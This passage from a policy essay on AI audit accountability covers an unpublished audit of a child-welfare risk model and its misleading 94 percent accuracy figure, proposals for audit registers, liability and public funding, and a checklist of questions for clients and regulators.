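Eticas would benefit from the extra audit funding that the paper recommends, and much of the evidence comes from Eticas's own work. The count also depends on definitions, and the paper describes one Brazilian audit as "second-party" in some places and "third-party" in another. But the count would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

In an unpublished audit in 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a Latin American government's model for scoring the risk to 3.9 million children. The developers had trained it to predict whether the authorities would separate a child from their family. They chose that target because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to the harm. The model's main score was 0.94 on a measure of how well it ranks children, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

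That figure hides a lot, because separation is rare, at about 3 in 1,000 children. At the threshold the system used, it flagged the top 5 percent and caught 73 percent of the separations. For every 100,000 children, this works out as follows:

- 300 children are later separated from their families;
- the model flags 5,000 children, including 219 of those 300;
- it misses the other 81;
- about 4.4 percent of the flagged children are later separated.

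A caseworker who heard "94 percent accurate" would be misled about both the children on the list and those left off it. Eticas recommended telling staff the detection rate instead. It delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the report never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard can't say whether anyone adopted the recommendations, and they assume the system is still running.

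They propose that funders write publication into the contract before anyone knows the findings. Medicine offers some support for this. After leading journals began in 2005 to publish only registered clinical trials, registrations on the main US register tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share that reported positive results fell from 57 percent before registration became compulsory to 8 percent afterwards. Other things may also have changed, but the size of the drop suggests that researchers previously had too much freedom to choose which outcomes to report.

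A register of AI audits could work in a similar way. Pellworth would record the auditor, scope and criteria before testing starts, and the entry would stay public even if Pellworth cancelled the audit. This would also expose auditor shopping. Pellworth would only have to disclose that an audit had begun and what it was meant to test, and could keep its code private.

### Liability and public money

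A vendor has less reason to mislead if it can lose money for a false statement, either for breach of contract or under US consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive advertising. But it follows from Selbst's argument that liability can also discourage vendors from recording risks, because careful lawyers will want fewer on record if each one might become evidence in a lawsuit. A good rule would therefore punish a vendor for stating something false or hiding a known problem, and give it some credit for disclosing a problem and fixing it. Vague statements such as "Pellworth takes fairness seriously" would remain difficult to punish because they are hard to prove false in court.

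Public funding addresses the source of the conflict of interest. Many assessors are small organisations that may depend on money from the AI companies they assess, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would provide accreditation and funding, and protect evaluators' independence. In Europe, the policy group interface has asked the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors and called for public grants and competitions to support them.

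Public money wouldn't be enough by itself. A government ministry and an international funder backed the audit of the child-welfare model, which went unpublished even though no vendor suppressed it. Public bodies can lose as much from a bad finding as companies can, particularly when they bought or paid for the system.

If a regulator could introduce only one of these remedies, it should probably choose a public register with a duty to publish findings. This is fairly cheap and helps outsiders see whether the auditors had access, who paid them and what they left out. New York's experience suggests that the duty must apply to every tool on a list that the regulator controls, so that missing findings can only mean that someone has not complied. The regulator also needs enough staff to repeat some audits without warning.

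### Questions to ask

CDT (2025) recommends that auditors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. A client or regulator with an audited assessment in hand should ask for those first, and then go further:

- **Which statements did the auditor test, and which did they take from the vendor?** Treat anything in the second group as the vendor's own claim.
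- **Does the audit cover this version, these settings and people like these?** An audit of Pellworth's tool on British applicants says little about Irish ones.
- **Who chose the scope and criteria, and what result would have been a fail?** If no result could have been, the audit was only a description.
- **Who chose and paid the auditor?** Ask about other contracts, recent jobs and job offers as well.
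- **What did the auditor ask to see and not get?**
- **Could the vendor veto, edit or redact the report, and did it?** If it redacted something, ask whether the conclusion depends on it.
- **Did the vendor start any other audits of this product?** Ask for a written answer, so that a false one has consequences.
- **Does the auditor accept the vendor's reasons, or only its conclusion?** If only the conclusion, find out what would make it stop being true.
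- **Which harms did nobody measure?** The answer should name the people who might suffer them.
- **What did the vendor change because of the findings, and who can make it change more?** The bank can refuse to renew the contract. A rejected applicant needs a regulator or a court.
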